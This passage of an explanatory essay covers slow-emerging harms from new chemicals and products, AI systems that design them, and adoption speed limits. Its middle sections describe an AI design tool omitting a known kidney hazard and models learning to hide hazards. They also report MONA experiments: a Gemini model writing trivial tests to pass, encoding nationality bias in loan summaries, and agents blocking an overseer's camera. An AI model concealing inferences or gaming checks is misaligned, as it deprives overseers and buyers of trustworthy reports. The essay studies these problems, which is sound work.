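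Searches for new designs can also screen for mechanisms of slow harm. Microsoft's researchers left PFAS out of their search for a coolant, and others could exclude every candidate with a long half-life, whatever its chemical family. A program could check hundreds of thousands of molecules if it could reliably estimate half-lives from their structure. Cousins and colleagues say that chemists still need many more breakdown tests on persistent chemicals before such estimates are good enough. Those tests take months, so chemists could fill this gap in the records without waiting decades.

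## How far the AI that proposes a design must be trusted

An AI system that can screen designs for slow hazards can also propose designs. People can check many of its claims within days. If it gives the wrong boiling point for a new liquid, measuring it will expose the error, whether the system miscalculated or had learned to give answers that please its users. But nobody can check that quickly whether the liquid will do harm in twenty years.

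Suppose a share h of a system's designs cause a certain harm, and a test catches a share d of the harmful ones. Then a share 1 − hd of all designs pass the test, and a share h(1 − d) pass despite being harmful. The chance that a design that passes is harmful is therefore h(1 − d)/(1 − hd). The table gives this chance for a careful system, which proposes a harmful design 1 time in 100, and a careless one, which does so 1 time in 5.

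| Share of harmful designs the test catches | Careful system (1 in 100) | Careless system (1 in 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| None | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |

Buyers can use either system's designs with little worry if the test is nearly perfect. But when the test ends before the harm begins, passing it doesn't reduce the risk, which depends entirely on how the system chose the design.

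### Two coolants that pass every test

Suppose a company asks two AI systems to each design a data-centre coolant. Both liquids cool well, don't catch fire or corrode the machines, and pass a 90-day study in rats. Coolant A causes no delayed harm, but coolant B gradually turns into a compound that damages the kidneys after about twenty years. The system that designed coolant B inferred this from the molecule's structure, but its report doesn't mention it.

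The two coolants have identical test results, so the company picks coolant B, which is slightly cheaper. For twenty years its customers have no reason to complain. Only the inference that the report left out could have changed the decision.

"Inferred" here means only that the system would have described the hazard if asked the right question. The system need not have intended to deceive anyone. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives such a case in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. The AI would have told him that the design could easily be turned into a bomb, but he never thought to ask.

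Training can also discourage a system from mentioning hazards. Wentworth compares this to a software company that pays its developers to reduce error messages on a manager's screen. They fix some bugs, but they also make the program fail silently. If reviewers approve fewer coolants when the report lists a hazard, a system trained on their approval can improve its score by finding safer coolants or by leaving hazards out of its reports, which is probably easier to learn.

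### Why late outcomes can't train the system

Developers often correct an AI system by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones, a method called reinforcement learning. This works when the results come quickly. If coolant B's harm appears after twenty years and the developer replaces its system once a year, the system that proposed coolant B will have been replaced twenty times before the developer can penalise the result.

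The developer could still train its newest version on the old case, but that version may be designing quite different chemicals, and it would learn little about them from one bad outcome twenty years earlier. The results that arrive in time, such as test scores and sales, are the same for both coolants, so training on them would not lead the system to prefer coolant A.

Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reviewing scientific papers, generalised from this problem in *The spectrum* (2022), which argues that developers should supervise how a system reaches an answer (process) instead of how well the answer turns out (outcomes). Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, though nobody had launched a telescope like it before. Archaeologists trust the age of a stone tool because they can follow the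 reasoning that dates the layer of sediment around it.

Ought points out that AI can learn to predict "30-minute consequences" more easily than "30-year consequences". It proposes breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. For the coolant, one step might be to list the ways the molecule can break down, another to estimate how fast each reaction runs, and a third to look up what the products do to animals. A chemist could check each step within days or weeks.

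The weakness of this approach is that it may not be competitive. Ought concedes that training a whole system on a single measured result will almost always improve that result, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones built from understandable parts. A company that supervises process may therefore find coolants more slowly than its rivals, and it will be decades before its customers can see how much the extra care helped.

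### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers tested a training method that follows similar reasoning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the total of all rewards, now and later. MONA adjusts each action using only two quantities:

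- the immediate reward for that action
- an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later on

MONA is a training method designed to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one that earns a high reward in a way the developers didn't want. An overseer judges each action in advance, without seeing how it turns out. The early action earns nothing from the later reward, so training doesn't reinforce the set-up.

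In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It earned a reward if the tests were correct, but nothing for making them thorough. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

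If an AI designs a coolant and also drafts the safety tests for it, every test may be sensible and the plan may still miss the one harm the coolant causes.

The second experiment is closer to concealment. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A second model checked the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

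The model given ordinary training scored well above 0.4, and the checker penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. For a woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised her finances when she was listed as Welsh and warned about her tiny margin when she was listed as English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities barely changed its score.

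A third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent could push two blocks into a hole in view of a camera. The game was supposed to end after one block, but agents trained to plan far enough ahead obstructed the camera and pushed in both, while MONA agents pushed in only one.

MONA would help with the coolant if the system's harmful behaviour took several steps, such as drafting a weak test plan now to earn a good result later. It wouldn't help if the system left the hazard out of its report, because that takes only one step, and an overseer who prefers clean reports would reward it immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not stop single-step cheating, and they recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

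The method also depends on the overseer's foresight. In theory, MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer's approval is perfect, but an overseer in 1930 would have approved of CFC-12. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the approval could come from a whole research project or a prediction market, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. That would improve the overseer's foresight, but it would be expensive, and even a team of chemists in 1930 would have had no theory linking chlorine to ozone.

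Using real results to improve the approval brings back the cheating. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summaries, the model again learned to signal nationality through the summaries' tone. For harms that take twenty years to appear, a company loses nothing by keeping real results out of the approval, because none exist yet. But it would also have to give up using the quick results, which it will want to use.

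MONA also rules out strategies that work for reasons no overseer understands, and the MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. For chemicals that will reach millions of people, that loss might be acceptable, since nobody can predict the slow effects of a design that nobody understands.

### Is it easier to check a design than to invent one?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he writes that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expects early powerful systems to learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects. For example, a system could train on months-long tests to predict how fast chemicals break down, then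 use that skill to design a coolant.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's reply, takes the opposite view. He predicts that close study of almost any of his household belongings, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, would reveal flaws he would have paid to avoid. Makers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't know to look for. Wentworth admits that testing this prediction would be costly, and he offers little data. One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features he hadn't noticed.

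For slow harms, how far the AI must be trusted depends largely on what people are checking. Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs was hard to think of, but other chemists could test parts of it within a few years by sending up instruments on balloons. Similarly, if an AI reports that a coolant it designed turns into a toxic compound, a laboratory can look for that compound. Christiano's claim seems right in such cases.

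A report that lists no hazards is much harder to check than one that lists some, because the chemist has to rule out every possible route to harm, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano's view therefore works best when the system reports, unprompted, what it has inferred.

Wentworth also objects that people may know too little to judge between AIs that disagree. He imagines a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder while one AI warns that the powder will explode and another says that the procedure reveals distant places. The lord can't tell which is right, and the obvious experiment is dangerous. Chemists today are much better able to judge such claims, but they may be unable to choose between two confident predictions about how a material unlike any they have studied will behave in its thirtieth year.

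Christiano partly agrees. He writes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving how to make AI do what people intend, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. The company that sells coolant B is in the same position, because it earns money for twenty years before anything goes wrong.

### Training a system to report what it has inferred

Researchers have begun to train AI models to report their own faults, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several methods. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer and rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of the answer's quality. If admitting a fault lowered the reward for the answer, training would teach the model to stay silent. The confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. In other work, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions,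 and the models also admitted to hidden objectives that they had not been trained to reveal.

*Split Personality Training* keeps the honest reporting in a small add-on that developers switch off while the model does its main work. Training the add-on can't make the model worse at designing coolants, so a company has less reason to skip the training.

These methods target a model's own mistakes and misconduct, whereas the kidney damage is a fact about a chemical. A model trained to admit that it cheated may still not disclose a hazard, so developers would need to train and test for hazard disclosure directly. They could give the system a design with a known slow hazard, ask only about its cooling performance, and see whether the answer mentions the hazard. This test takes minutes, even when the hazard took forty years to discover. It works less well for famous cases such as CFC-12, because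 a model may have learned to recite them.

Because this feedback is quick, developers can correct their methods by trial and error. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, considers whether careful iteration could turn a fairly capable AI that is already more or less under control into one that fully accepts correction. Its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail. An AI that designs coolants is a more modest goal than a superintelligence.

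### Ignorance and concealment in the record

No training method would have made Midgley's human team warn anyone about the ozone layer. The table shows, for six earlier cases, whether a designer who reported everything it knew would have prevented much of the harm.

| Case | What people knew | Would full disclosure have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Nobody connected it with ozone until 1974 | No |
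| Diethylstilbestrol | Nobody had linked it to cancer in daughters before the first cases | No |
| Leaded petrol | Lead was a known poison, and doctors warned about exhaust in 1925 | Little, because the warnings were public |
| Alloy 600 | A French laboratory had cracked it in hot water by about 1960 | Little, because builders used it despite the tests |
| Waterloo gas pipe | The maker left out some unfavourable results for a similar plastic | Perhaps, though the maker said the results may have been invalid |
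| PFAS | An internal 3M document in the 1980s warned about persistence | Probably, by bringing limits forward |

In the first two cases the cause was ignorance, in the middle two people had warnings and went ahead anyway, and in the last two concealment mattered most. Wentworth uses leaded petrol as his example of a harm that only decades of large-scale use could reveal. He is right about the damage to children's IQ, but Henderson predicted slow, widespread poisoning before most Americans had used the fuel. Six famous cases can't show how common each cause is, but they suggest that an honest designer would have prevented only some of these disasters.

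An AI system's honesty about the designs it proposes may matter more as such systems learn more than the people who use them, because more of the knowledge about future harm will exist only in the system. Suppose 100 of a system's designs have hazards that appear only years later. If the system can infer 10 of these hazards, complete honesty leaves 90 unreported. If it can infer 60, complete honesty leaves 40 unreported, while silence still leaves all 100.

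A capable AI asked about CFCs in the early 1970s might have predicted the danger at once, because the reaction rates were already known. In 1930 it could only have warned that they would persist.

A company can measure how well a system predicts half-lives and battery lifetimes, because those results arrive within months. A good record on these is some evidence that its twenty-year predictions are reliable, provided the slow harm works through the same chemistry. Even an honest and skilled system can't protect against harm from a mechanism that science hasn't discovered. The only protection is to limit how many people a new design reaches before its effects have had time to appear.

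## How fast to scale up a new design

The number of people a new design reaches before its effects appear depends on how fast its use grows.

### Doubling times and delays

If use of a product doubles every D years and a harm appears L years after first use, use grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the first users fall ill.

| Time until the harm appears | Use doubles every 5 years | Use doubles every 2 years | Use doubles every year |
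|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1,024 | About 1 million |
| 30 years | 64 | 32,768 | About 1 billion |

The largest factors are impossible in practice because the product would run out of customers. A product that starts with 10,000 users and doubles every year would reach everyone on Earth within 20 years.

Suppose a product starts with 1,000 users and makes 1 user in 100 ill after ten years. Ten of the first users fall ill in year 10. If use has doubled every five years, there are 4,000 users by then, and about 40 of them will fall ill even if sales stop that day. If use has doubled every year, there are 1,024,000 users, and about 10,240 will fall ill. Fast growth also makes the product look safer than it is. Doctors would see ten cases among about a million users, a rate of 1 in 100,000, because only 1 user in 1,024 has used it for ten years.

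Use also keeps growing during the years spent tracing the illness and agreeing on a ban. Two more years quadruple the number of users if use doubles every year, but add only about a third if it doubles every five years.

A persistent substance keeps doing damage after sales stop. If releases double every D years, so does the amount in the environment. If a harm goes unnoticed for L years, that amount doubles L/D times. After a ban, it must halve as many times to return to the level at which the harm began, which takes h × L/D years for a substance with a half-life of h years. With a half-life of five years and a harm that takes ten years to notice, recovery takes 10 years if releases doubled every five years and 50 years if they doubled every year.

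By the same formula, to keep use from growing more than eightfold before the appearance of a harm that takes 20 years to emerge, a regulator would have to keep the doubling time at six years and eight months or longer.

### Waiting helps only if people learn something

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wilderness when building can't be undone and better information might arrive later. They showed that a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify building, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, because building now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

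Imagine a new material that would earn 10 units of benefit in its first decade. After that there is a 90 per cent chance that it proves harmless and earns another 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it proves harmful and costs 600, because nobody can remove it. The expected value of each choice is:

- release now: 10 + 90 − 60 = 40
- wait ten years, find out which is true, and release only a harmless material: 90
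- wait ten years, learn nothing, and release it anyway: 90 − 60 = 30

Immediate release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40 is more than zero. Waiting ten years is worth more than twice as much if the answer is found in that time, but otherwise it only loses the first decade's benefit.

Information about slow harms often depends on use, whereas Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. If nobody uses a coolant for ten years, nobody gains ten years' experience of it. Science advances in the meantime, but even that may depend on use, as it did with CFCs.

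### Two views of how people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology, such as generative AI, that raises productivity but may also cause damage. People learn about the danger over time, whatever the sectors do. In the model, the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and speeding up later.

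If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in productivity makes slower adoption optimal, because a more productive technology would also do more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 draft stated the result without requiring the damage to be large. With that requirement, the theory gives less support for slowing the adoption of designs whose worst case is mild.

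Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A uniform rule for all sectors helps, but generally isn't enough. By that reasoning, regulators should not set the same pace of adoption for a cancer drug and a coolant.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people learn about harms only by using the technology. Under this assumption, delay postpones the knowledge as well as the benefits, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if users can easily go back to what they had before.

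Which assumption is reasonable depends on how rare the harm is, how late it appears, and whether it depends on the total amount in use.

| Kind of harm | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and quick | A drug reaction in 1 patient in 50,000 | More users |
| Common and late | Blood cancers after eli-cel | A small early group, followed for years |
| Rare and late | Cancer in the daughters of women who took DES | Many early users, followed for decades |
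| Dependent on the total amount | Ozone loss from CFCs | Heavy use, or atmospheric measurements and a theory |

Gans's argument works for rare, quick reactions, because doctors will see them sooner if more people take the drug. It fails for the cancers after eli-cel. The evidence came from the 67 boys in the trials, and treating 10,000 more in the same years would not have produced it any sooner. The wait for late harms begins only when people start using the product, so a sensible plan would be to recruit a moderate number of early users quickly and then limit growth while waiting to see whether harms appear.

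### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The firm learns both by doing, as the scale grows, and by waiting, as time passes. It can pause but can't scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either cares less about the harm than the rest of society does or keeps more of the gains.

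The model allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed. Observing a few users for ten years and many users for one year may reveal less than observing many users for ten years. Ozone loss from CFCs became visible only after years of wide use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale in each period and uses what it has learned so far to decide how far to raise the cap. The firm pays nothing and may scale up as slowly as it likes, but it may not exceed the cap. This policy is best only in the sense that, whatever the firm knows privately, no other policy guarantees society a better result in the worst case.

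A firm that worries less about harm than society does will stay below the cap only if it has seen something alarming or expects to learn more soon. Society gains from its caution in either case, so the regulator doesn't need the firm to report what it knows. A rule that didn't depend on such reports would have been useful with 3M and its PFAS.

A regulator may also want to change its policy halfway, and a firm that expects this will adjust its behaviour. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that among the policies with the same guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to keep at every stage.

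*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax is a poor substitute for a cap on scale. In its model, the firm learns only by scaling up. Under a tax that rises steadily with scale, the worst case is a technology whose harms are rare and extreme. Each stage without a disaster makes the firm just optimistic enough to continue, long after society would have wanted it to stop. A fixed fee with a hard cap on scale prevents this.

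When harms appear late, there may be no evidence for such optimism. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a product is harmful, and that a harmful product would have a 20 per cent chance each year of causing a visible disaster. After five years without a disaster, they should lower their estimate from 10 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. But if the harm can't appear before year ten, those five years provide no evidence of safety, and the estimate should still be 10 per cent.

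The speed limit also gives people time to reduce the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that people can make safe over time by passing laws or inventing remedies, assuming that this is harder once the technology is in wide use. The same kind of cap is still the best policy in the extended model.

The model leaves out several features of slow harms. The gain or loss in each period depends on the current scale, so the model does not separately account for disease already caused by past exposure or gas left over from earlier sales. It covers one technology, whereas AI may produce hundreds of designs that each stay within their cap and together do serious damage. Most importantly, the regulator must already have some idea of how likely harm is and how quickly evidence will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to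 enforce them.

### What delay costs

A slow start would forgo some benefits even if every cap were set at the right level. If two products each begin with 1,000 users and save one life a year for every 10,000 users, then over ten years the one whose use doubles every year saves about 148 lives, and the one whose use doubles every five years saves about two.

If the product also has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a hidden harm that kills 1 user in 100 after ten years, the expected number of deaths is 102 with fast growth and less than one with slow growth. After subtracting these deaths, fast growth still saves about 45 lives and slow growth about 2. If the chance of a hidden harm is 2 per cent, the expected deaths with fast growth double to about 205 and slow growth is better. The right speed therefore depends on the chance of a hidden harm, which surveys of past products cannot establish.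 If the product only saves its buyers a little money, as a slightly cheaper coolant would, fast growth has almost no benefit to offset the deaths.

Economists have tried to measure the cost of delay for medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) and found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half. Patients were wasting less money on drugs that didn't work, but he calculated that the loss of useful new drugs cost them much more. He estimated that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on everything they spent on medicines.

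Peltzman's estimate depends on how many drugs companies would have launched without the law. He extrapolated from the years before 1962, but the decline had already started by then and also happened in countries without the law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence the law did real damage to innovation, but something else caused much of the decline. The FDA also reviewed about 3,400 drugs from before 1962 and judged roughly three in ten ineffective, so fewer launches did not always mean losing a useful drug.

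William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, coined the term "drug lag" when he showed that Britain got many new drugs before the United States did. He estimated that practolol, a type of heart drug called a beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had been prescribing it since 1970. From 1974 they reported that some long-term patients had developed eye damage, which blinded a few, and that others had scar tissue around the bowel. The manufacturer withdrew the tablets soon afterwards.

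Wardell was still right about beta blockers in general. Other beta blockers prevented deaths after a heart attack without practolol's side effects, but the FDA did not approve one for that use until 1981. The delay spared American patients practolol's late harm, but many more of them probably died for lack of these drugs.

The lag has since reversed. In 2012 Nicholas Downing and his colleagues found that most new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe in the previous decade had reached American patients first, so Americans are now often the first people exposed to a late harm. Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that the 1992 law that sped up FDA reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The benefits appear to clearly outweigh the harms, but the estimate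 could include only harms known by then.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates the value of speeding up science as a whole. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then asks how much harm new technology would have to do, through engineered viruses, to cancel this out. If there is no risk that civilisation ends, the viruses would have to kill an extra 0.15 per cent or so of people every year, roughly one and a half times the excess death rate from covid in 2021.

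Clancy compares this figure with forecasts from a tournament on catastrophic risks. People with a record of accurate forecasting expected engineered pandemics to add 0.0021 per cent a year to the death rate, and biosecurity specialists expected 0.0385 per cent. Both are far below the break-even point, but including the risk of human extinction can change the answer. The specialists' forecasts of that risk are about 140 times as high as the other group's. If the specialists are right, and the long-run future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare, in one version of the model it would be better not to speed up science.

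His model fits slow harms less well, because he assumes that dangers spread within months while benefits take decades to reach most people. With slow harms, the benefits come first and the damage appears later. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that forecasts no longer apply, so an effect 30 years away counts for a little over half as much as one today.

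The World Bank researchers estimated that lead alone killed 5.5 million people in 2019, about 0.07 per cent of the world's population and nearly half of Clancy's break-even figure. The comparison is rough, since people were mining lead long before modern science and other estimates of the deaths are much lower. But it suggests that such calculations should include slow harms as well as pandemics.

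Governments could also let companies grow as fast as they like and make them pay for any damage afterwards. That has drawbacks too. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability might be extended. A company may also no longer exist when a slow harm appears. The maker of the cracked solar backsheets went bankrupt within a few years.

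### Starting small and following everyone

Some regulators already control how fast a product spreads, or at least track its first users. With Sanofi's dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, use expanded faster than follow-up. Sanofi had tested it on more than 30,000 children in two large trials. In the third year of follow-up, more of the youngest vaccinated children than expected went into hospital with dengue. Regulators approved the vaccine for people aged nine and over, and in April 2016 the Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren.

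In November 2017 Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine raised the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. By then more than 800,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose. A later analysis of the trials covered children aged 2 to 16 who had not had dengue before. Over five years, 3.1 per cent of the vaccinated children were hospitalised with dengue, compared with 1.9 per cent of the unvaccinated children. The vaccine protected children who had already had dengue. A delay of two years would have let doctors test children's blood for past infection first, though some children would have missed a vaccine that would have helped them. The scandal also made many Filipino parents distrust other vaccines.

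Registries, which record every patient who receives a product, work well when the damage is easy to count. The ASR, a metal hip joint made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, went on sale in 2003. In 2007, Australia's national joint registry found that surgeons were replacing unusually many of them. The company did not recall the joint worldwide until August 2010, after British registry data showed that about one in eight needed replacing within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 by then.

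The FDA asks companies to follow patients for up to 15 years after gene therapies that insert DNA into their chromosomes, because of the leukaemias in the early SCID-X1 trials. Five years of follow-up would have missed some of the blood cancers in patients treated with eli-cel.

The FDA also found cancers after CAR-T therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's own immune cells to attack a tumour. By the end of 2023 it knew of 22 cancers of the same type of immune cell, after more than 27,000 treatments. Where doctors had good records, the cancers had appeared within two years. The FDA now advises doctors to monitor these patients for life. This monitoring detects harm but doesn't limit how many people receive the treatment in the meantime. High prices and small numbers of patients have limited the use of gene therapy by accident.

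### Test pieces that age ahead of the fleet

Neutrons slowly make the steel of a reactor's pressure vessel brittle. Operators can't cut samples from a vessel in use, so they hang capsules holding samples of the same steel inside it, closer to the core than the wall is, where the samples absorb neutrons up to about three times as fast. Every few years they take out a capsule and break the samples with a swinging hammer to measure how brittle they have become. If the samples age three times as fast as the wall, those removed after ten years show how brittle the wall will be after thirty.

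These results have helped many American plants extend their licences from 40 years to 60. As with oven tests, though, a dose absorbed quickly may not do the same damage as an equal dose absorbed slowly. Researchers have long suspected that clusters of manganese, nickel and silicon form in some steels only after decades of exposure and then make the steel brittle faster. Fast-ageing samples might not reveal this in time.

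Aircraft rules go further and limit use according to test progress. Under American regulations, a manufacturer may sell a new airliner before it has finished bending and pressurising a complete test airframe thousands of times. But until the test is over, no aircraft may make more than half the number of flights simulated on the test airframe. This is very close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, except that it caps the number of flights each aircraft makes instead of the number of aircraft sold.

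Makers of other products could borrow the idea by giving an early group of users a head start of H years before general sale. The growth factor then falls from 2^(L/D) to 2^((L − H)/D). If a harm takes ten years to appear and use doubles every year, a five-year head start cuts the factor from 1,024 to 32. By the rule of three, an early group of 300 people is enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 100.

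### Monitoring networks

A harm that depends on the total amount in use won't show up in a small early group, so somebody has to measure the environment itself. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) describes the network that does this for ozone. It has more than 50 Dobson instruments and 85 Brewer instruments in 55 countries. Weather services also send up balloons at about 50 sites to measure ozone at different heights. Another network, described in *Achievements and future strategy for NDACC* (Petropavlovskikh et al., 2026), has taken measurements since 1991 and now has nearly 120 stations. Scientists use its measurements to check satellites.

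Technicians must calibrate a Brewer ozone instrument every two years and a Dobson every five, and the readings have to stay accurate to within 1 to 3 per cent for decades. Ozone outside the polar regions fell by about 5 per cent, so a 3 per cent drift in an instrument could hide more than half of that loss.

Monitoring has repeatedly exposed errors in what countries report. In the latest figures, from Dulguerov and colleagues, known sources of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 should have released between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes in 2023, but measurements of the air put the total at about 14,200 tonnes. Together with the rise in CFC-11 that Montzka found, this gap is the best argument for funding monitoring stations that usually detect nothing unusual.

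The ozone monitoring network is nevertheless shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), which cites the WMO. Many instruments are old, and Japan has closed a calibration centre that served Asia and the south-west Pacific. Much of the maintenance depends on a voluntary fund that had paid for only 21 projects by early 2026, 23 years after governments set it up.

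Monitoring coverage for the banned gases was already poor. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* quotes a 2020 report by ozone research managers, who found stations largely absent from South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia. Since 2021 governments have moved from studying these gaps to planning pilot stations. Later funding can fill gaps in coverage, but it can't recover the measurements that a closed station would have taken.

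### Products that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a drug within days, but it cannot recover a long-lived gas once it has been released. European rules ask for more data on a chemical as its production grows, which makes little sense for a gas that lasts a century, because the early releases happen before the longer tests are finished. Cousins and colleagues' proposal to restrict persistent chemicals would close this gap. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, however, covers a persistent chemical only if it also builds up in living things, travels long distances and is likely to cause significant harm. Its first list of 12 substances included PCBs, which the United States had stopped making 22 years earlier.

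The European Union's rules on genetically modified organisms are stricter, because living things can multiply after release. Under a 2001 directive, developers must proceed step by step, loosening containment and enlarging the release only if the results of each step show that the next one is safe. Approval for sale lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal, and companies must monitor the crop throughout.

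The EU procedure is meant to adjust the pace of scaling up as evidence comes in, but it has nearly stopped expansion altogether. European farmers have grown hardly any genetically modified crops commercially except one insect-resistant maize, which the EU approved in 1998. Farmers elsewhere have planted such crops on a vast scale since 1996, and a large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that eating them was riskier than eating ordinary crops. Europe may have applied its strictest procedure to the wrong product, since maize rarely survives outside a farmer's field, while a persistent refrigerant stays in the air for decades even if it is later banned.
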